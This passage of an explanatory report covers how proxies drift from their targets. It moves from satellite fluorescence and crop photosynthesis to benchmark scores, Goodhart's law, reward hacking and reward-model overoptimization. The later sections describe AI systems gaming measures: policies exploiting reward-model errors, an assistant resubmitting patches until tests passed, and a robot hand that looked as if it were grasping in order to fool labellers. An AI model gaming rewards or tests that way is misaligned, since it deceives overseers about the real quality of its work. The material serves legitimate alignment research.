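In *Application of satellite solar-induced chlorophyll fluorescence to understanding large-scale variations in vegetation*, Jeong and colleagues (2017) compared spring and autumn in forests between 40° and 55° N, using data from 2009 to 2011. In spring, both solar-induced chlorophyll fluorescence (SIF) and the greenness index NDVI increased linearly with temperature. In autumn, NDVI was still linearly related to temperature, but SIF and gross primary production (GPP) were not. They call this a seasonal hysteresis.

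This loop has temperature on its horizontal axis, so it is evidence against using temperature as a proxy for photosynthesis, not against using SIF. If SIF and GPP follow the same loop against temperature, a plot of one against the other can still be a single line, and SIF would track GPP equally well in both seasons. The variable missing from the temperature plot is probably light, which limits the productivity of boreal forests in autumn.

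In the study, NDVI stayed high for about 46 days longer than SIF, so the forest could look green in autumn after photosynthesis had declined. Walther and colleagues found the opposite error with EVI, which fell too early in evergreen forests. An analyst therefore can't apply one seasonal correction to every greenness index and forest.

### Two findings from Niwot Ridge

Two studies of Niwot Ridge, a conifer forest at 3,050 metres in Colorado, directly compared solar-induced fluorescence (SIF) with gross primary production (GPP) and seem to disagree. The amount of light the needles absorb there changes little with the seasons.

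Magney, Bowling and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanistic evidence for tracking the seasonality of photosynthesis with solar-induced fluorescence*, conclude that solar-induced fluorescence (SIF) can track the seasonality of photosynthesis precisely. SIF explained between 62% and 92% of the variance in gross primary production (GPP), and the slope of the relation was the same from hourly to weekly timescales. The fluorescence yield also followed seasonal changes in the pigments that protect needles from excess light.

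Yang, Magney and colleagues (2022), in *Gross primary production (GPP) and red solar induced fluorescence (SIF) respond differently*, used the same type of spectrometer at the same site and plotted half-hourly SIF and GPP against sunlight for each month of 2018. SIF already rose with sunlight in February and March, but GPP stayed at zero until April. From May to September, GPP levelled off in strong light while SIF kept rising.

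The early start probably occurs because the needles' light-absorbing machinery recovers before the tree can move water. Frozen trunks block the flow of sap, and *Seasonality of photosynthesis of a Rocky Mountain subalpine forest* links seasonal changes in GPP to trunk thaw and the state of the protective pigments. Those pigments take part in a form of heat loss that persists overnight in winter. In *Sustained nonphotochemical quenching shapes the seasonal pattern of solar-induced fluorescence*, Raczka, Porcar-Castell and colleagues (2019) identify this heat loss as the main way a high-elevation conifer forest sheds excess light in winter, and their land-surface model simulated SIF better once they included it. Thaw and pigment state are therefore good candidates for S.

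Yang and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict SIF and GPP from the weather. In spring, adding soil moisture or the amount of snow as an input alongside sunlight clearly improved predictions of GPP but not of SIF. Adding SIF to sunlight barely improved predictions of GPP, whereas adding PRI, the index that responds to protective pigments, helped a lot in spring. In summer, GPP was related to canopy conductance, a measure of how easily water vapour leaves the needles (R² = 0.44), but SIF was not (R² = 0.04).

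Both studies can be right, because a correlation over the year gives little weight to a mismatch in months when both quantities are small. In this invented year, SIF and GPP agree perfectly except from February to April:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIF | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
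| GPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Solar-induced fluorescence (SIF) explains 96% of the variance in gross primary production (GPP), so it is a good proxy for how productive each month is. It is a bad proxy for the start of the growing season, which it places in February, two months early. The same SIF value of 3 also corresponds to a GPP of 1 in April and 3 in October.

Drought may also have contributed to the difference. In 2018 the forest received about half its usual precipitation, and drought can reduce GPP more than SIF. Yang and colleagues had only red SIF because a detector failed, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since the earlier study found that red and far-red SIF tracked GPP equally well at this site.

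SIF has also risen early at sites other than Niwot Ridge. Yang and colleagues cite a boreal forest study in which satellite SIF put the start of spring up to a month earlier than the towers did, enough to throw off estimates of seasonal GPP by more than 20%. In Walther and colleagues' evergreen forests, SIF led greenness by a month. For part of that month, the trees could therefore have been fluorescing without taking up carbon, although modelled GPP there tracked SIF. At another boreal site, SIF rose just as the stems were taking up water again, so it may have been a better guide to spring there.

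### A two-week gap in soybean fields

In crops, SIF can also peak earlier in the season than GPP, so the proxy falls while the target is still rising. *Difference in Seasonal Peak Timing of Soybean Far-Red SIF and GPP Explained* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found this in three of four soybean fields, where SIF peaked 14 to 17 days before GPP.

Across sunny days, the correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 at the site where the peaks were 14 to 17 days apart, compared with 0.96 where they coincided. Someone who saw only the lower correlations would probably still consider SIF a good proxy, and for most of the season they would be right.

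Wu and colleagues trace the gap, which looks like a lag, to two variables with different seasonal courses. SIF mainly followed absorbed light, while GPP mainly followed the total chlorophyll in the canopy. Once a crop's leaves intercept nearly all the light, extra leaves add chlorophyll but little absorbed light, so GPP can keep rising after SIF has levelled off. In their simulations, the gap also depended on when leaf chlorophyll peaked and on leaf angle.

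A correction that shifts SIF by 15 days would line up the peaks in a field with a 15-day gap but misalign them in the field where they already coincided. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a measurement of chlorophyll, which has a better chance of working in both.

The direction of the loop also varies. When SIF peaks before GPP, a given SIF reading corresponds to more GPP on the way down than on the way up. Chen and colleagues found low ratios of GPP to SIF in autumn, which suggests the opposite pattern, with less GPP for the same reading, although an intercept in the relation could account for some of the drop in the ratio.

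### Benchmark scores and training on the test task

Language models can also reach the same reading by different paths. A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by using more computing power for general training, or by training the model on material that resembles the test, such as question-and-answer templates added to the general training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the second method "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data.

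They tested 56 base models, which had general training but no fine-tuning on a smaller, specialised dataset. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. At equal computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

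Developers rarely publish their training data, so this comparison can't prove what the newer models were trained on. An experiment on the older models supports the explanation. Fine-tuning some of them on task data gave them an advantage of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over the versions without that fine-tuning. Giving both groups the same further fine-tuning removed the advantage.

The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more, and they had not simply memorised test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant advantage under the usual scoring, which counts the option the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question as its answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by more than 11 points. Making the reverse change to MMLU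 nearly eliminated their lead there.

Models with equal scores can therefore differ in how much computing power was used to train them. If an older and a newer model both score 50% on MMLU, the older one probably used more, because with equal computing power it would have scored lower. After the same fine-tuning, scores depend almost entirely on computing power, so the older model should score higher. The amount of training on the test task corresponds to S, and fine-tuning every model brings S to a similar level without anyone having to measure it.

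How much this matters depends on the target. For a user whose work resembles the test, training on the test task really does improve the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used benchmarks to measure the effect of fine-tuning, so their results show how well the models perform after adaptation to those tasks, which is narrower than general usefulness.

### Equal scores before further training

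Training history can also affect what happens to a model after the test. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained copies of a nine-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, for the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95% of 221 held-out problems.

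Sheikh next trained both copies on several thousand everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The copy trained once on each solution still solved about 95%, but the drilled copy fell to 86.0%. After a shorter stage at three times the learning rate (the size of each training step), the drilled copy solved only 59.3%, while the other again kept its score. A third copy, trained on the drilled copy's problems just as often but with a different solution each time, was unharmed, so the damage came from repeating the same texts rather than from the small number of problems.

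Whether the equal scores were misleading again depends on the target. They accurately reflected what the two copies could do at the time, but did not reliably predict how the copies would perform after a developer adapted them for another purpose, which many users of a released model need to know.

The drilled copy could recover its mathematical ability. After the harsher stage, a single update of reasoning training raised its score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. The extra loss under the harsher stage ranged from about 13 to 61 points across runs and sets of drilled problems, so Sheikh claims only the direction of the effect.

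### An experiment that could show a loop

Neither study demonstrates a full hysteresis loop, so for now the term is an analogy when applied to AI evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models with different histories, which gives two branches but no path between them. The score of Sheikh's drilled model fell and rose again, but showing a loop also requires measuring a separate target at matching scores on the way down and on the way up.

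A direct test for hysteresis would raise one model's score on a coding benchmark and then lower it again. Researchers would train the model in small steps on benchmark-like tasks, then on unrelated material until its score fell back to the starting point, saving copies throughout. They would then pair copies that had the same score on the way up and on the way down, and compare the share of each copy's patches that human reviewers accept. With 2,000 independent patches per copy, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would stand out from sampling noise.

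A gap alone would not establish hysteresis. The researchers would have to repeat the cycle with slower training to see whether the loop shrinks, as it would if a lag caused the gap. They would also have to run a second cycle to see whether the model retraces the first or drifts away from it. They would need several runs of each test because Sheikh's results varied so much.

An easier first step would be to test Sheikh's models. One copy of the drilled model scored 86.0% while its score was falling, after the everyday instructions, and another scored 84.7% while recovering from the harsher stage. Mathematicians could grade written proofs from both copies to see whether models with nearly the same score are equally good at mathematics.

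## Divergence caused by optimising the proxy

Using a proxy can itself make it stop tracking its target, whereas the heatwave in Spain and the H1N1 pandemic would have happened whether or not anyone was using one. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is whatever people aim for, which this report calls the proxy M, not the target Y.

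The simplest kind of pressure is selection. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a decision-maker who keeps only the cases with a proxy reading above some threshold. This selection creates a distribution shift. If a developer tests 1,000 versions of a coding assistant and releases the one with the highest pass rate M, the calibration population P contains all 1,000 versions, while the population of use Q contains only the released one.

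Selection alone doesn't change the relation between M and Y. Versions with a pass rate of 60% have the same average acceptance rate whether or not the developer picks from them. If f gives the average Y in P at each reading of M, it remains accurate for the selected cases, so the divergence D is zero, provided P contained enough cases with readings as high as theirs.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

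Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

A regressional effect arises because an imperfect proxy is the target plus an error, so selecting high readings also selects large positive errors. The top scorer among 1,000 assistants is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in its tests. A regressional effect can be recognised because the shortfall already appears in the calibration data, where high scorers are on average worse than their scores indicate.

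An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches readings at which the old relation no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, so the damage at the highest readings is worse than the calibration implies. Or the analyst may have fitted a straight line to a relation that curves outside the observed range. In either case f is accurate up to some reading and wrong beyond it, whether or not the extreme cases were selected.

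A causal effect occurs when somebody intervenes to raise M and thereby changes its relation to Y. Suppose students' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, that skill varies less between students, and a score on one test becomes a weaker guide to the other. The effect shows up as a difference in average Y between cases whose scores somebody raised and cases that reached the same scores unaided. The assistant that resubmitted patches until the tests passed was an example of this effect.

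Adversarial effects come from other people pursuing their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Since people with such goals could use any of the other mechanisms, the pattern of errors may not identify an adversarial effect. Timing and motive are better evidence, because the divergence starts when people learn that the proxy is rewarded and is largest where they have the most to gain.

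The mechanism behind the divergence determines which data can correct the proxy. Old calibration data are enough to correct a regressional effect. An extremal effect requires new measurements of the target at high proxy values. After a causal or adversarial effect, even ordinary values need recalibrating, because the relation between proxy and target has changed.

### How much of a high score is real

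The regressional effect has an exact formula in the simplest case. Let M = Y + e, where the target Y and the error e are independent, normally distributed and average zero. To find the expected target at a score of m, write Y as a multiple of the score plus a remainder, Y = kM + r, and choose k so that r is uncorrelated with M:

Cov(Y − kM, M) = var(Y) − k × (var(Y) + var(e)) = 0

k = var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(e))

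Because M and r are jointly normal, being uncorrelated makes them independent. The average of r is therefore zero at every score, which leaves

E(Y | M = m) = m × var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(e))

With equal variances, a score of 4 implies an expected target of 2 and an expected error of 2, while a score of 6 implies an expected target of 3. Selecting for higher scores still helps, but each extra point of score raises the expected target by only half a point, however high the score is. A developer who took the score of 4 at face value would overestimate the target by 2 on average. Using f(m) = m/2 would remove this bias.

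The correlation still falls. If both variances are 1, M and Y have a correlation of 0.71 over all cases but only 0.27 among those that score above 4, about one case in 430. These cases are much better than average, with a mean target value of 2.2 compared with 0 for the whole population, but their scores are a poor guide to which of them is best.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign: the correlation fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but the target keeps rising. They also allow the error to depend on the target. If Y and e are jointly normal with covariance c, then at high thresholds the average target is approximately the threshold multiplied by

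(var(Y) + c) / (var(Y) + var(e) + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of Y and M. If the proxy was positively correlated with the target at the start, the multiplier is positive, and no amount of selection makes the proxy harmful. This guarantee depends on the normal distribution.

### The tails of the error

The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

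Suppose the error is independent of the target. A case with a target of 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass a threshold than a case with a target of 0. How much this raises its chance of passing depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The table gives the probability that the better case passes, divided by the probability that the worse one does, for a normal error with variance 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

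| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that strict selection strongly favours the case with the higher true value. If errors are exponentially distributed, raising the threshold doesn't increase this advantage. If errors follow a power law, an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9, and the advantage disappears.

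*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how the average target value changes as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. When the target and the error are both normally distributed, the average rises steadily. When the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, it rises to a plateau. If the error follows a power law instead, the average rises at first and then falls back to its value without selection. When both the target and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. If the target does, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to it at extreme values.

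When the proxy's error follows a power law, stricter selection undoes the earlier gains in the target, which is why El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe optimisation as harmful in this case. If the error is also independent of the target, the selected cases cannot have a lower average target value than the full set, because a case with a higher target value is always at least as likely to pass the threshold.

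They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9, they advise keeping at least about half of the candidates, and at 0.99, at least 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.99, they estimate the limit at roughly one candidate in 50 billion. One can therefore infer very little about how hard it is safe to optimise from a correlation measured over the whole population.

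### Errors that depend on the target

For selection to do worse than no selection, the error has to depend on the target. A light tail is then no protection.

In an invented example, the target Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy M equals Y except when Y is between −2 and −1. In that range, M equals Y plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. These cases could be bad answers that sometimes fool a grader. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of Y, and the correlation between M and Y is 0.80.

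| Threshold on M | Share of cases that pass | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | −0.97 |

Moderate selection works well, but at a threshold of 4, good cases are so rare that poor cases that score high by chance outnumber them by about 16 to 1. A calibration sample of 1,000 cases would probably contain three or four scores above 3 and none above 4, so an analyst would be unlikely to see the reversal in advance.

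Kwa and colleagues give a milder example of the same kind, in which the error affects only cases with a target between −1 and 1. Under strict selection, the average target tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because noisy cases with targets near 1 need the smallest error to pass. Their point still holds, because the average levels off at 1 even though Y has no upper limit.

Dependence between the error and the target can even reverse the effect of the error's tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the target is lowest. Strict selection then drives the target to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every value of the target but has its heaviest tail where the target is lowest. In this case, the average target falls without limit.

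El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user over 100 rounds. The proxy and the target both score the user's satisfaction, but the proxy underestimates how far past content shapes what the user wants next. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest target score was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a target score of 986. They acknowledge that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a wrong assumption about users can produce a large error where the proxy is highest.

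### Optimisation under a KL limit

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The penalty is meant to keep outputs close to those on which the reward model is accurate.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed error can defeat this safeguard. Suppose the starting model's outputs earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new model could copy the starting model almost all the time but, with probability 10/t, give one of the outputs that earn more than t. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is approximately

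(10/t) × ln(10t²)

This is about 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence) when t = 10,000 and about 0.0003 nats when t = 1,000,000. If the rewards were normal with variance 1, raising their average by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

If the rare outputs get their high rewards because of error, the new model is no more useful than the old one, despite its much higher average reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a target with no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the target arbitrarily high.

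Kwa and colleagues then examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a chat model. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. A search for high-reward text also found nothing that would let a policy gain much reward with little KL divergence. If the best text from the search made up 1% of a policy's outputs, it would add about 13 nats of divergence and barely raise the average reward. These tests measured rewards, not errors, so they support light-tailed errors only indirectly. If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why true quality eventually falls in measured overoptimisation curves, and Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence between error and target.

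### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, leave the distribution of errors aside and ask whether a proxy and a target can disagree at all. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

M(π) > M(π′) and Y(π) < Y(π′)

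where M(π) and Y(π) are the expected total rewards of a policy under the proxy and the target.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because any set of rooms it ranks higher contains at least one more rewarded room, which is worth as much to the owner as the unrewarded kitchen.

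The second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns an average of 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot may use any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does, or if either the proxy or the target gives every policy the same value.

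*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' theorem for finite sets of policies. Under this version, any target has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. The only condition is that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability conservative. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if optimisation would never reach that pair. In the normal example, a case with a score of 4 and a target of 1 forms such a pair with a case that has a score of 3 and a target of 2, yet selecting on the score keeps raising the average target. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)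 restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the target under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the target than the reference policy.

### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

A disagreement between proxy and target may be harmless if it is rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a shift in which disagreements are rare during training and common afterwards. Its example is a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to that corner is a proxy goal.

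A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. Under a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of the deployment mazes, and all other mazes are non-distinguishing.

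Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is 1%, β is 90% and C is 0.5. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 of reward on average in training. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce this mouse. In deployment, the mouse could lose more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average.

This differs from a Goodhart effect because the developer rewarded the true goal throughout. The mouse may have learned the proxy goal, but nobody selected on it. Training in more mazes with the cheese elsewhere would therefore help, but a better reward function would not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy which nearly minimises its worst shortfall over all mazes is also nearly optimal in deployment. In their experiments, training methods based on this principle were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced a mouse with the wrong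 goal. The proof assumes that developers can train in mazes that distinguish the two goals and reward the right behaviour there.

### Does enough optimisation always ruin a proxy?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. The core of their argument has four premises:

1. The proxy always differs from the target, because nobody can specify human preferences exactly and training data are finite.
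2. Strong optimisation favours cases in which the difference is large.
3. Beyond some point, further optimisation therefore lowers the target.
4. Nobody can locate that point in advance.

In the light-tailed normal example, half of the proxy's variance is error, so it differs from the target. Optimisation also selects for large errors, and the expected error grows from 2 at a score of 4 to 3 at a score of 6. But the expected target value grows by the same amount, so the third premise is false in this example. The proxy remains useful under optimisation even though the expected error grows without limit.

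Maier and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on the tails, but they consider the harmful outcome a plausible default because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. However, having many dimensions isn't enough to produce a heavy tail, because a sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has light tails. A heavy tail would require at least one dimension to allow extreme errors, or the errors to be linked. Maier and colleagues also point out that nobody can know the tail of the error without a formal description of the target, which is a good reason not to assume a light tail but isn't evidence of a heavy one.

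The fourth premise does not apply to the normal example, which has no breaking point to locate, but it is much stronger where one exists. In the example with noisy poor cases, the average target peaks at a threshold near 2, and 1,000 calibration cases would give hardly any warning. The argument therefore supports limiting optimisation as a precaution, but does not show that enough optimisation always ruins a proxy. Developers might also see the decline as it happens if they keep measuring the target.

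In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks what is wrong with proxies. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that simple metrics distort people's values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but replies that a proxy leaves things out by definition and can still be worth using when the target is too complicated to measure. For Neth, the question is when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

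Neth starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the target depends on several features, the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The argument against proxies has two premises. The first, which is a theorem, is that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, because any resources still spent on omitted features could raise the proxy instead. The second, which needs a defence, is that it is bad for all omitted features to be at their minimum. Together they imply that maximising the proxy is bad.

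Suppose the target is happiness plus beauty, Y = x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone, M = x. Neither x nor y can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The target is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the target is 4.25. This is a fall from 6 if x and y both start at 3, but a rise from 4 if they both start at 2.

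Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm does not distinguish between these two starting points. It guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and it excludes any target that has a worst possible value. Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. This condition holds when both features start at 3 but not when both start at 2. Where it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the target lower than it began, though the theorem does not establish how soon.

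The proxy fails here because happiness and beauty compete for the same resources. The error, M − Y = −y, always lies between −4.25 and 0, so extreme values play no part. In the normal example, by contrast, a larger error does not reduce the target. Whether strong optimisation ruins a proxy therefore depends both on the tail of the error and on whether raising the proxy uses up something the target needs.

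A failing proxy can still be the best option. In the example, maximising the proxy instead of the target loses about 2.4 points. If the effort of measuring beauty would outweigh that loss, people do better to keep using the proxy. Neth also suggests optimising a proxy until the target starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better one. People then need to know only whether the target is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell if the damage is delayed or something else is also lowering the target.

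## Reward models under optimisation

Neth's advice to optimise a proxy until the target starts to fall works only if someone can tell when that happens. Researchers have measured this point for reward models, but mostly with a stand-in for human judgement.

### Fitting a reward model

The training data for a reward model are comparisons in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. The developer then adds a final layer to another language model so that it outputs a single number for each answer, the reward r, and trains it to give the higher reward to the answer the person chose.

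Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is 1 higher, it is 73%, and if A's reward is 3 higher, it is 95%. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

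log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

This loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward does not change it. A reward of 2 can therefore be judged only by comparing it with the rewards of other answers.

### How optimisation moves the outputs

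Developers use the rewards in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the language model itself, which is then called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With the usual KL penalty, the objective is

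average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Both methods produce a distribution shift. The calibration population P consists of answers the starting model typically writes, because those are the answers people compared. The population of use Q consists of answers with unusually high rewards. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence from the starting model of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. It can only pick answers the starting model could have written. In reinforcement learning, each round starts from the policy produced by the previous round, so the shift accumulates.

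Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a stock phrase that the reward model overrates. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, only about 20 of the 200,000 answers would contain the phrase, so the data would do little to correct the error. With best-of-16 selection, the phrase would appear among the candidates for about 0.16% of prompts, but reinforcement learning could put it in every answer.

In a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert says that in real training runs the reward usually keeps climbing while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

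### A gold model in place of people

Plotting this decline requires measuring the target at many points in training, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it gave the higher reward. They used 90,000 of these labels to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They recorded both rewards while optimising against each proxy. The proxy's reward is M and the gold reward is Y.

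The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward among 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

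Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be positive constants fitted to the data. Measured from the starting model's average, the gold reward R was approximately

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·d.

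With invented constants, the curves look like this:

| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In the best-of-n column, a developer would reach the peak by choosing among about 1,400 answers per prompt and would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. In practice, the compute needed for sampling limits the damage from best-of-n, but reinforcement learning has no such limit.

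Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start, because its slope there is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same logarithmic formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, but a parabola in d fitted them too. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

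Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising, as in the regressional example above. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to an extremal effect, in which the proxy scores answers unlike those in its training data.

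The experiment cannot show when people would have stopped preferring the optimised answers, because the gold model is only a proxy for human preferences. The gold model and the smaller proxies share an architecture, so they may share mistakes. If both overrate long answers, for example, the gold reward keeps rising as the answers get longer, even after people would have stopped preferring them. Human labellers can also choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for more capable policies.

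### How much optimisation the data can support

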